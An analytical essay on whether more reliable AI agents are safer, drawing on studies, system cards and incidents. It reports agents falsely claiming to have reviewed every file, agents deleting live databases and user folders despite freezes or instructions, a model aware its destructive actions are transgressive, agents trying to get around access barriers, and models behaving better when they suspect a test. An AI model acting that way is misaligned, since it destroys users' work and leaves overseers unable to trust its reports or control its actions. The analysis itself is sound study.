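Smyth and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether more capable agents report more honestly. They asked agents running on twelve current models to review every file in a collection and say how they had done it. The files fitted within each model's limits and nothing blocked the work. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent gave a misleading report, either claiming to have read everything or not mentioning the gap.

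| Model | Runs in which it read every file | Misleading reports in all runs | Misleading reports in unfinished reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 62% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 36% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 40% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 75% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 74% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 56% | 95% |

GPT-5.6-sol misled the user less often than GPT-5.6-luna, almost entirely because it finished more reviews and so had fewer unfinished ones to hide. When they did leave a review unfinished, the two models were about equally likely to mislead the user. Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on how often either company's models misled the user about unfinished reviews. A company that published only the overall rate could present an improvement in reading files as an improvement in honesty.

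Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The rates don't apply to everyday work, because the researchers made the collections large and tangled after simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims.

Some of the misleading reports may also be mistakes. When the researchers required agents to use subagents, the number of files read rose, but Claude agents that still left gaps became more likely to mislead. An agent that delegates its reading may not know exactly what the subagents skipped. Under the MASK standard, which counts only explicit falsehoods as lies, an agent that merely fails to mention a gap hasn't lied.

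After the trouble with o3, OpenAI tried to train this behavior away by giving models impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their unfinished reviews. Without an untrained version for comparison, we can't conclude that the training had no effect. It may have taught the models to admit that a task is impossible, but not to admit that they skipped part of a tedious one.

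Real coding sessions provide tentative evidence of the same separation between skill and honest reporting. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analyzed 20,574 sessions for problems that developers complained about. Problems per user message fell over time, but agents' false reports made up a growing share of them. The researchers suggest that training rewards working code, which is easy to test, more than honest reporting, which isn't. However, false reports may not have become more frequent, since problems overall became rarer, and the growth in their share was not statistically significant when the researchers looked separately at agents in code editors and agents on the command line.

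Developers can also check an agent's reports without changing the agent. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a report, the log of the work behind it and a checklist based on their categories of false claims. It caught 87% of the false claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When asked simply to look for false claims, the same model caught 60%. Such a checker would have flagged the billing agent's message whether the cause was ignorance, overconfidence or dishonesty, and it doesn't change the agent's own abilities. It would also spare users some back-and-forth, since clearing up a false report took an average of four further messages and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time.

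## Accidental damage and the difference between reliable and safe

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out an AI agent from the coding company Replit. He had put the project under a freeze, which meant the agent was not supposed to change anything, but it deleted the live database. Fortune (2025), drawing on Lemkin's posts, reported that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back to an earlier version, but he recovered the data himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also undid database changes.

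An agent might do this because it didn't know what a command would destroy, misjudged what it was allowed to do, or broke an instruction it had understood. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty and had run commands without the required approval. It also wrote that it had disregarded a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). A language model asked to explain a disaster will write something plausible whatever the real cause was, so this apparent confession doesn't establish that the agent knowingly broke a rule.

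The information available to the agent is better evidence. Lemkin declared the freeze before the deletion, so the agent had the instruction unless the text the model was reading no longer included it. The empty queries suggest that the agent may also have thought the database was already empty. If so, it broke the freeze without expecting to destroy anything. It probably made its claim about the rollback out of ignorance.

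### Two accidents from 2026

In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it found that its credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live database and its backups. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless the user explicitly asked for them.

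An AI coding agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Rental businesses had to reconstruct their reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. The agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying and had not checked how volumes were shared between environments, according to Particle News's summary of its explanation.

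If that account is right, three explanations fit the nine-second accident. The agent didn't know that the volume held live data, though it could have found out. It also broke its instructions, because deleting a volume is destructive even in staging. And it may have misjudged its authority by assuming that a login token that could delete the volume gave it permission to do so.

The second accident has a simpler cause. In July, several people reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files while working in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, traced the deletions to $HOME, a variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder on many computers (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model tried to point $HOME at a temporary folder, then made what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake" and deleted the real personal folder. This mostly happened when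 users had given Codex full access to the computer and switched off its protections.

Here the agent meant to delete something it was allowed to delete but hit the wrong target. OpenAI had already seen the same model destroy things for a different reason. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, reported that the model went beyond users' intentions more often than its predecessor. In one internal case, a user authorized the agent to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. According to OpenAI, the agent couldn't find them, so it deleted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be lost. The agent could see that the names didn't match, but it misjudged how far the user's permission went.

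### Mistakes and misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. It classifies harm as a mistake if the system didn't know that its outputs would have harmful consequences its developer didn't intend, and as misalignment if the system knowingly caused harm against the developer's intent. In the paper's example of a mistake, an agent that runs a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and burns the line out by overloading it.

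The $HOME deletions are mistakes by this definition. So is a case from September 2026, if the developer's account is accurate. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a since-removed Reddit post in which a developer said Claude Code had erased 48,218 files from a live project. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) explains that the developer had told the agent to modify only a test copy, but the agent misread where the copy ended because of a directory junction, a Windows link that makes one folder appear inside another. The agent seems to have followed the instruction as well as it could, given its mistaken picture of the disk.

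The Replit and PocketOS agents are harder to classify. Each broke a rule it had been given, but it isn't clear that either knew it was about to destroy live data. The agent with the virtual machines knew that it was deleting machines the user hadn't named, but it may not have known that they held anything of value. Shah and colleagues' short definitions depend only on whether an agent knows that its action will do harm, not on whether it knows that the action is forbidden.

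But they use "knowing" very broadly, to include cases where training has given a model an "instinctive" bias and cases where the model makes no attempt to hide what it does. A trained habit of going ahead without permission might therefore count as misalignment, even if the agent never considered the damage. They also expect many real cases to mix the two, and recommend combining the remedies.

Some evidence suggests that not all destructive actions come from ignorance. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal activity, found signs that the model is aware that these actions are transgressive while it takes them. Teaching the model more about file systems would not fix this problem.

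Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan. They consider only harm serious enough to affect humanity as a whole, and they think mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause it. A mistake involves no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should work about as well for AI as it has for people. They still list four remedies: better AI capabilities, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, "shields" that check whether an action is safe, and releasing systems in stages.

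Google DeepMind's safety researchers count better capabilities as a remedy for accidents, which supports the view that reliability research prevents harm. But they put accidents outside the research they think matters most, which supports those who would rather spend safety budgets elsewhere. Neither point rules out counting the loss of a company's database as a safety failure, because their paper was not meant to cover harm of that size.

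The comparison with human mistakes may also be too reassuring. A person deleting 48,000 files has time to notice that something looks wrong, and a colleague has time to object, but an agent can finish in under two minutes. People also make different mistakes, while every copy of a model can share a flaw, as several GPT-5.6 users discovered within days. Testing can still catch such errors, but precautions that depend on somebody noticing in time will work less well.

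### Trying and succeeding

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, separated intent from competence in his 2018 essay *Clarifying "AI alignment"*. He calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. An aligned AI can still fail by misunderstanding an instruction or not seeing that an action has a bad side effect. In his example, an AI buys apples because it thinks its user likes them, when the user prefers oranges. Christiano counts this as aligned behavior, so teaching the AI more about the user would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

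On this view, the agent that wiped $HOME was aligned but clumsy. The agent with the virtual machines was trying to clear away three machines because it thought the user wanted that. But the user presumably also wanted to keep any machine they hadn't named, and the agent gave little weight to that. In most accidents where an agent breaks a rule, it similarly pursues one thing the user wants at the expense of another, so it isn't clear whether the agent is "trying to do what the user wants".

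Carelessness is the hardest case. Suppose an agent deletes a volume that it believes belongs to staging, without running the one command that would show which environment uses it. In Google DeepMind's terms, this is a mistake, because the agent didn't know that the data was live. But if a person did the same thing, we would blame a lack of care, not knowledge. Christiano's model of alignment is an assistant trying their hardest, and somebody who skips an easy check before an irreversible step isn't doing that.

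A developer could find out which problem an agent has by changing the situation but not the model. If the agent checks the volume when told that a wrong deletion would be a disaster, it already has the skill, and the fault is in its default behavior. If it tries to check and still picks the wrong volume, it lacks the skill.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes something close to this experiment, run in simulated workplace software with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items, much like the three Alder entries. The older GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases, and in 0.0% when it was given a policy listing the situations in which it must stop and ask the user. The policy may have made the model more careful or told it something new about what users want, but either way the model didn't need to become better at using software.

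### Why engineers separate reliability from safety

Engineers who work on dangerous machinery faced a version of this problem long before AI agents. Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies accidents in complex systems, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that reliability and safety are different properties and neither guarantees the other. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it doesn't cause unacceptable losses. A reliable component can therefore cause an accident if its specification is wrong for the situation.

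One of Leveson's examples is a chemical reactor in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. Its programmers had been told to make it sound an alarm and leave every setting unchanged if any fault occurred. The computer had just added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and froze the settings. It had done exactly what its designers asked, but the flow of water stayed low, so the reactor overheated and its contents escaped into the air.

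A system can be unreliable but safe. A railway signal that turns red whenever its wiring breaks is very unreliable if the wiring breaks every week. But each failure stops the trains, so it doesn't cause a collision. Similarly, an agent that can only work on a disposable copy of a database might ruin the copy nine times out of ten and never harm the original.

The PocketOS accident resembles the reactor case. Railway's interface received a request to delete a volume, along with a valid token, and deleted it at once, as its designers intended. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, put more weight on the systems around the model than on the model's decision. The interface asked for no confirmation, the backups sat on the same volume as the data, and tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach the live system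 from staging. The agent made a bad decision, and the parts around it reliably carried it out, deleting the backups along with the data.

Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, so testing one component can't establish it. This weakens any claim that a model is "safe" because it rarely deletes the wrong thing. It also means people can make an agent safer without changing the model.

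As with the reactor, stopping an agent is not always safe, though many people's first idea for a safe agent is one that stops whenever it is unsure. Stopping usually works when the agent is editing a document, but an agent that stops halfway through moving customer accounts between databases could leave some of them in neither place. Developers have to work out a safe stopping point for each task.

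### How often and how badly

The harm an agent does by accident depends on how often it makes mistakes and how much damage each one does. Suppose agent A deletes the wrong data once in every 1,000 tasks, but its company keeps good backups, so each accident costs $100 in staff time. Agent B does this once in every 10,000 tasks, but its company has no backups, so each accident costs $50,000. Accidents then cost an average of 10 cents per task for agent A and $5 for agent B, so B does fifty times as much damage per task even though it is ten times more reliable by the usual standard.

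Averages are also a poor guide when a single loss could ruin a company. A small firm might easily afford an average of $5 per task and still go bankrupt after its first $50,000 accident. This supports the Princeton team's decision to keep its severity measure out of its overall reliability score.

The severity of an accident depends heavily on luck and preparation. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He got them back because the file-storage service Dropbox had kept them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. In TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere*, the production reportedly lost hundreds of days of work and had to postpone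 its premiere. Neither account suggests that the second agent was worse than the first.

Nobody knows how common such accidents are. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Cyera, which sells protection against such losses, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. The number of tasks agents carried out in the same period is unknown, so the count doesn't give a rate.

Failures can also become more severe as they become rarer. According to hugobowne's summary in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview to be its best-aligned model at the time but also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. One reason was that a more capable model does more harm when it does act badly. It may also choose methods that people find harder to follow, so they are less likely to catch a bad action in time.

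### What the system cards measure

OpenAI's tests for GPT-5.6 included one for accidental overwriting. The agent has to complete a difficult task while the files contain changes by the user that it should leave alone. The researchers add these changes deliberately, in places where the agent is likely to destroy them. OpenAI reports how often each model left the user's work intact and how often it did so while also completing the task correctly. Subtracting one from the other gives the share of runs that failed harmlessly:

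| Model | Completed the task, no damage | Failed the task, no damage | Overwrote the user's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 39% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 37% | 44% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 32% | 41% | 27% |

Sol matches GPT-5.5 on the combined measure, as OpenAI says, but it overwrote the user's work about 40% more often. It made up for this by succeeding slightly more often in the runs where it did no damage. A company that looked only at the first column would miss the difference. The last column alone would also be misleading, since an agent that did nothing would get a perfect 0%.

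The comparison may be a little unfair to Sol, because OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious but trained the GPT-5.6 models to work without them. Within the GPT-5.6 family, the larger models completed more tasks and did less damage, so on this test capability and safety rose together.

Reliability and safety don't always rise together, and persistence is one reason. OpenAI found that Sol did seriously objectionable things more often than GPT-5.5 in simulations of the company's own coding work, and suspects that this was partly because Sol was more persistent. An agent that keeps looking for another way finishes more tasks, but it is also more likely to delete a different machine when it can't find the one it was told to delete. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* notes that telling the model to be especially persistent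 makes the problem worse.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did much better. One new test put each model in front of a barrier, such as a message denying it access. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In the simulated workplaces, Astra took no destructive actions, with or without the confirmation policy:

| Model | Destructive actions, no policy | Destructive actions, with policy | Any unwanted outcome, no policy | Any unwanted outcome, with policy |
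|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.4% | 0.0% | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.4% | 0.0% | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The wider category includes unauthorized purchases, leaked data and messages the agent had no permission to send. For the older models, the policy more than halved these outcomes. Training cut the rate much further, to 3.4% without the policy. Rare events take many runs to detect, so the zeros are uncertain. An agent that takes no destructive actions in 300 runs could still have a true rate of about 1%, which would be far too high for an agent working on a company's only database.

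OpenAI also replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks and had another model flag misbehavior on a scale from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, compared with 73 for Sol, a gap too large to be chance. But Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, against 2.8% for Sol, so it might have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. When OpenAI left out every task where either model mentioned that possibility, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags.

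The scale doesn't measure how much damage an accident does. Level 3 covers behavior that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 applies only if the behavior is part of a broader misaligned plan, so an agent that carelessly erased a company's only database couldn't reach it. This is sensible for a laboratory looking for early signs of scheming. OpenAI remarks that most misaligned behavior is minor but can occasionally be much worse, as in the July break-in at Hugging Face. But customers who want to know how much damage an accident might do to them need a different scale.

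### Limiting the damage

After the PocketOS accident, Railway recovered the data. Its website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its programming interface, which agents use, deleted volumes immediately. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway now delays all deletions by 48 hours. Agents are no better at their jobs and just as likely to delete the wrong volume, but customers now have two days to notice.

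Replit made changes of the same kind after Lemkin's accident. It began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a similar protection in Codex, an approval setting that lets the agent read files freely but makes it ask before changing them. Codex also has a filter that blocks certain commands, such as deleting everything in $HOME, whatever the user has approved. OpenAI widened that filter two days after the first reports of lost files.

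These measures work in different ways, and only some make the agent better at its tasks:

| Measure | Fewer wrong deletions? | Less lost in each one? | More tasks completed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots and delayed deletion | No | Yes | No |
| Narrow permissions | Yes, outside the permitted area | Yes | No, and sometimes fewer |
| Confirmation before irreversible steps | Yes, if the person is paying attention | No | Rarely, and work is slower |
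| Training the agent to check its target | Yes | No | Somewhat |
| A better understanding of files and databases | Yes | No | Yes |

A person who has to confirm fifty harmless steps a day will soon approve them without reading them. OpenAI also separately tests for agents that ask when the task is already clear, which it treats as a way of avoiding work. A good policy therefore requires confirmation only for the few steps that can't be undone, and an agent needs some skill to recognize them.

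Snapshots can also belong in the last column if the agent itself uses them. An agent that can restore yesterday's database may try a risky repair, see that it failed, and try another. It will complete more tasks than an agent that gets only one attempt. The snapshot software that people use to limit damage from accidents therefore also raises capability when the agent uses it to recover from its own errors.

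Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that, as part of OpenAI's longer-term response to the $HOME problem, deletion commands now verify their target before they run. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI told Codex not to reuse variables like $HOME and trained the model to avoid destructive behavior. The check on deletion commands would protect users regardless of how capable the model is. The training changes the model, so OpenAI would have to measure completed tasks as well as deleted files to find out whether the training had made the agent more capable, more careful, or only more hesitant.

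## Whether fewer errors per task mean less harm in total

If OpenAI's fixes made agents delete the wrong files only a tenth as often, companies might trust agents with more of their files and stop checking the agents' work. Each task would be safer, but agents might destroy more data in total.

The argument behind this worry is that companies keep agents away from important work, or supervise them closely, because agents make mistakes. If agents make fewer mistakes, companies will use them more and supervise them less. Total harm depends on how much companies use agents as well as on how often agents go wrong, so it can rise while the error rate falls.

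People agree that total harm depends on how many tasks agents do as well as how often they make errors. They disagree about how much companies and users change their behavior when agents improve, and about whether a few more accidents would matter if agents also did far more useful work.

### The risk equation

Hendrycks and Mazeika break risk down in a way that is common in safety engineering:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

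The hazard is a source of danger, including how common and severe it is. Exposure is how much people or property come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. A driver can reduce the hazard by slowing down, exposure by choosing less dangerous roads, and vulnerability by wearing a seatbelt. A longer version of the equation divides the result by the ability to cope with an accident and recover from it. The equation isn't meant for exact calculation, and the multiplication signs only show that the factors interact.

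When agents might delete the wrong data, the hazard is their tendency to make that mistake. Exposure grows with the number of tasks they carry out unchecked on live data. A company with only one copy of its data is highly vulnerable. People who make the exposure argument accept that reliability research reduces the hazard, but they expect exposure to grow by more than the hazard falls.

Take an invented company whose agents do 10,000 unsupervised tasks a month, with one accident in every 100 tasks:

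| Situation | Unsupervised tasks a month | Accident rate | Accidents a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| Better agents, same use | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Better agents, twenty times the use | 200,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 200 |
| Same agents, twenty times the use | 200,000 | 1 in 100 | 2,000 |

If the accident rate falls by a factor of r and use grows by a factor of u, the number of accidents changes by a factor of u/r. Here u/r is 20/10, so accidents double. They would have fallen if use had grown less than tenfold. If the company also gave its agents more important work and each accident did twice as much damage as a result, total harm would fall only if use grew less than fivefold.

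The last row of the table matters because use might have grown without the improvement. Suppose falling prices alone would have led the company to use agents ten times as much. It would then have had 1,000 accidents a month with the old agents, but it has 200 with the better ones. Accidents have doubled since the start, yet the research prevents 800 a month. To show that reliability research increases harm, someone would have to show that the research itself caused most of the extra use, not just that accidents went up as agents became more reliable.

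### What holds companies back

Developers restrict agents because of the mistakes they make. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams and a survey of the developers of 86 agents that were in regular use or on trial. Of the agents surveyed, 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. When developers named their top priority, 38% chose a category that covers reliability, robustness and scalability, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Some teams gave their agents read-only access, so an agent investigating a fault could write a report for the engineers but couldn't change the live system.

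Teams often plan to loosen these limits. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (2026), a study of practitioners, describes companies that start agents on simple tasks and gradually give them more autonomy, testing them along the way. More reliable agents would presumably move through those stages faster.

But reliability is only one of the barriers to wider use. In ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026*, a vendor's survey, 43% of companies named reliability or hallucinations as a barrier, 42% named security and privacy, and 40% named accuracy. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* puts more weight on money, because many companies can't show that an agent will pay for itself. Reliability is part of that problem too, since an agent saves little if somebody has to check all its work. Still, a company worried about leaking customer data won't increase its use twentyfold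 just because its agents make fewer mistakes. Pan and colleagues also think human checks may remain a deliberate part of the design even after agents improve.

Many companies have deployed agents without waiting for them to become reliable. In a July 2025 survey reported by Fortune (2025), 43% of 603 business and technology leaders trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks. Sinch, a communications company, later surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers, most of whose companies already had agents in production. According to the University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, 74% had withdrawn a customer-facing agent after launch. The leading reason was exposed customer data, followed by hallucinations or damage to the brand.

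Both sides can use the Sinch results. Companies deployed agents that weren't ready, so more reliable agents would have prevented harm. But the companies limited that harm by withdrawing the agents, and they would have kept more reliable ones running. Settling the question would require knowing how much use grows when the error rate halves, which none of these surveys shows.

### How closely people supervise agents

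People give agents more freedom as they gain experience with them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Part of the increase may come from people getting around to changing the default settings, which at the time required approval for each action.

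Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that these users had stopped approving every step and watched for signs of trouble. That may work well for a program going in the wrong direction, but it wouldn't have helped PocketOS, whose database was deleted in nine seconds.

Autonomy also seems to grow when the models haven't changed. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of Claude Code's longest turns (the top 0.1%) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. If so, exposure could keep growing for some time even if reliability stopped improving. That weakens the exposure argument, although users may have been slow to respond to earlier improvements.

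The work is becoming more important too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October to April. Over that period, the share of sessions spent operating software (which includes deploying programs and running live systems) rose from 14% to 21%, and the estimated value of an average session rose by 27%. A mistake in a session spent operating software could do more harm than one in a session spent fixing code on a programmer's own computer.

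Even so, most actions were fairly safe. In the earlier study, Anthropic estimated that a human was involved in some way in 73% of the tool calls made by its business customers' agents, and that only 0.8% of the calls were irreversible. That is still about 8,000 irreversible actions in a sample of nearly a million calls. Claude made these estimates from limited information, so they are rough.

### Complacency

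A person can be involved without paying much attention. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes over routine work and leaves people to watch for rare failures, a task they do badly. They also lose the practice they would need to take over. In flight-simulation experiments published in 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found that people missed more failures of an automated monitoring system when its reliability was constant than when it varied. The tendency to stop checking a system that usually works is called automation complacency.

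Something similar happens with coding agents. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

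In this experiment, growing inattention raised the share of dangerous commands approved only from about 83% to about 95%, an increase of one seventh, because the testers were poor reviewers from the start. Complacency does much more damage when it affects a careful reviewer. If someone who used to catch 90% of an agent's errors relaxes and catches only 50%, the share that gets through rises fivefold. A tenfold fall in the agent's error rate would then only halve the number of accidents, even if the company used the agent no more than before.

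Anthropic ran the same dangerous commands through auto mode, in which a separate automated check reviews each action. The check blocked 89% of them and let 116 through, while the testers had let 910 through. If agents attempted such commands at a constant rate, their use would have to grow nearly eightfold before the check let through more than the testers had. Business customers who adopted auto mode proposed only about 25% more code changes.

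The gap may be smaller in practice. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, a 2.6-fold difference. Flagged sessions don't show the rate across all sessions, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. But on these figures, the extra use is much too small to cancel the benefit.

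### When competitors respond to safer technology

People sometimes respond to a safety measure by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) gives the example of seatbelt laws, which the economist Sam Peltzman linked in 1975 to more aggressive driving. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds models of AI competition, says such responses usually reduce the benefit of a safety measure without eliminating it. It warns that competition could make the problem worse with AI.

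A hypothetical company is choosing between a cautious product with a 2% chance of causing a disaster and a more powerful one with a 10% chance. It finds 10% too dangerous and releases the cautious product. Then researchers cut the powerful product's risk to 6%, and the company decides to take that risk before a rival does. The chance of disaster has tripled, although the research made neither product more dangerous. If the researchers had cut the risk to 1%, the same switch would have halved the chance of disaster.

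Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study this effect in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models two states racing to deploy a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both. Each state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, 0 if it wins, and −e if it loses, where e is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how hostile the states are to each other.

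In one of their examples, e is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries a risk of more than about 20%, both states can hold back, deploying only a weaker version if the one behind catches up. If the risk is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version available. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% therefore raises the overall chance of disaster. Reducing it further brings the overall chance back down, because both states are already deploying the most powerful version they can.

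More hostility between states makes a disaster more likely, but it also makes safety research more likely to help, since very hostile states would deploy the powerful version anyway. Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, so the result doesn't depend on one state's disaster harming the other.

The answer also depends on other assumptions. Modeling Cooperation describes a related model by Trager, Dafoe and others in which competition can completely cancel the benefit of a safety improvement. An improvement raises total risk in this model only under restrictive assumptions, which the group considers highly unlikely in practice. Safety improvements help most when companies are already pushing performance as far as they can, because they then have little room to take more risk.

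In an illustrative scenario from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), more productive safety research leads AI companies to speed up capability research, which cancels part of the safety gain. Three companies divide their computing power between customers, capability research and safety research, and Gan assumes that the chance of a catastrophe starts at 75%. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies didn't speed up, the chance would fall to 63%. But they respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the chance falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements that Gan tried, the companies' response cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain.

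Some experimental evidence also suggests that competitive position affects how much risk people take. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind made participants more likely to choose unsafe development over safe development.

All this work is about races to build powerful technology. It applies only loosely to a company deciding whether an agent should update customer records, because there is no single prize for being the first to stop checking an agent's work. The models are more relevant to the companies that build agents, which might use an improvement in reliability to release a more autonomous product sooner. But the models give different results on whether that would cancel the safety benefit, and none of them uses data on how AI companies have responded to safer technology.

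### More accidents can still be a good trade

The benefits of agents also grow with use. Suppose each task at the invented company is worth $5 and each accident costs $200. At the start, its agents produce $50,000 of value a month and cause $20,000 of damage. With better agents and twenty times the use, they produce $1 million and cause $40,000 of damage. Damage doubles, but the net benefit rises from $30,000 to $960,000.

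That is a good reply if the people who suffer the accidents also share in the benefits. It is weaker when the company keeps the benefits and its customers bear the losses. The car rental firms that had to reconstruct their bookings after the PocketOS accident hadn't chosen to give an agent access to that data. The reply fails for a catastrophe that nobody could recover from. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that society can accept some ordinary risk but can't tolerate even one permanent catastrophe.

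The extra tasks may also replace work that people did badly. Suppose people previously did the 190,000 additional tasks that the invented company's agents took on. If they had an accident once in every 200 tasks, they caused 950 accidents a month. With the agents' original 100, the old total was 1,050, so the new total of 200 is a large improvement. If people had an accident only once in every 5,000 tasks, the old total was 138, and the change made things worse. The old and new totals are equal if people had one accident in every 1,900 tasks.

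Anyone who counts accidents by agents also needs to know whether people did the work before, because if nobody did, all the accidents are new. Among the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed, 72% were meant to reduce the hours people spent on tasks, which suggests that many agents take over existing work. A fair comparison between agents and people must also include severity, since an agent can do more damage than a person before anyone notices.

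### Why engineers still add safeguards

Carmakers install seatbelts even though some drivers will go faster with them. Engineers expect people to respond to a safeguard, so they look at what happens when people use it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this view to AI. It warns against confusing better performance with better safety, and notes that safety features can encourage riskier behavior. It concludes that people should judge an AI system's safety in the setting where they use it, not that developers should leave systems prone to error.

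Keeping agents unreliable would be a poor way to limit their use. It would not help companies that deploy them anyway, and it would give everyone else worse tools. A company worried about exposure can limit it directly. For example, it could adopt a more reliable agent but keep the old permissions and human checks until it has measured accidents per month as well as per task.

The exposure argument also applies to measures that almost everyone would call safety work. Backups, delayed deletion and automated checks all make people more willing to let agents work alone, and Anthropic advertises auto mode partly as a way to run agents longer without supervision. If extra use disqualified reliability research as safety work, it would disqualify these safeguards too.

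## What reliability does for an agent with harmful goals or a harmful user

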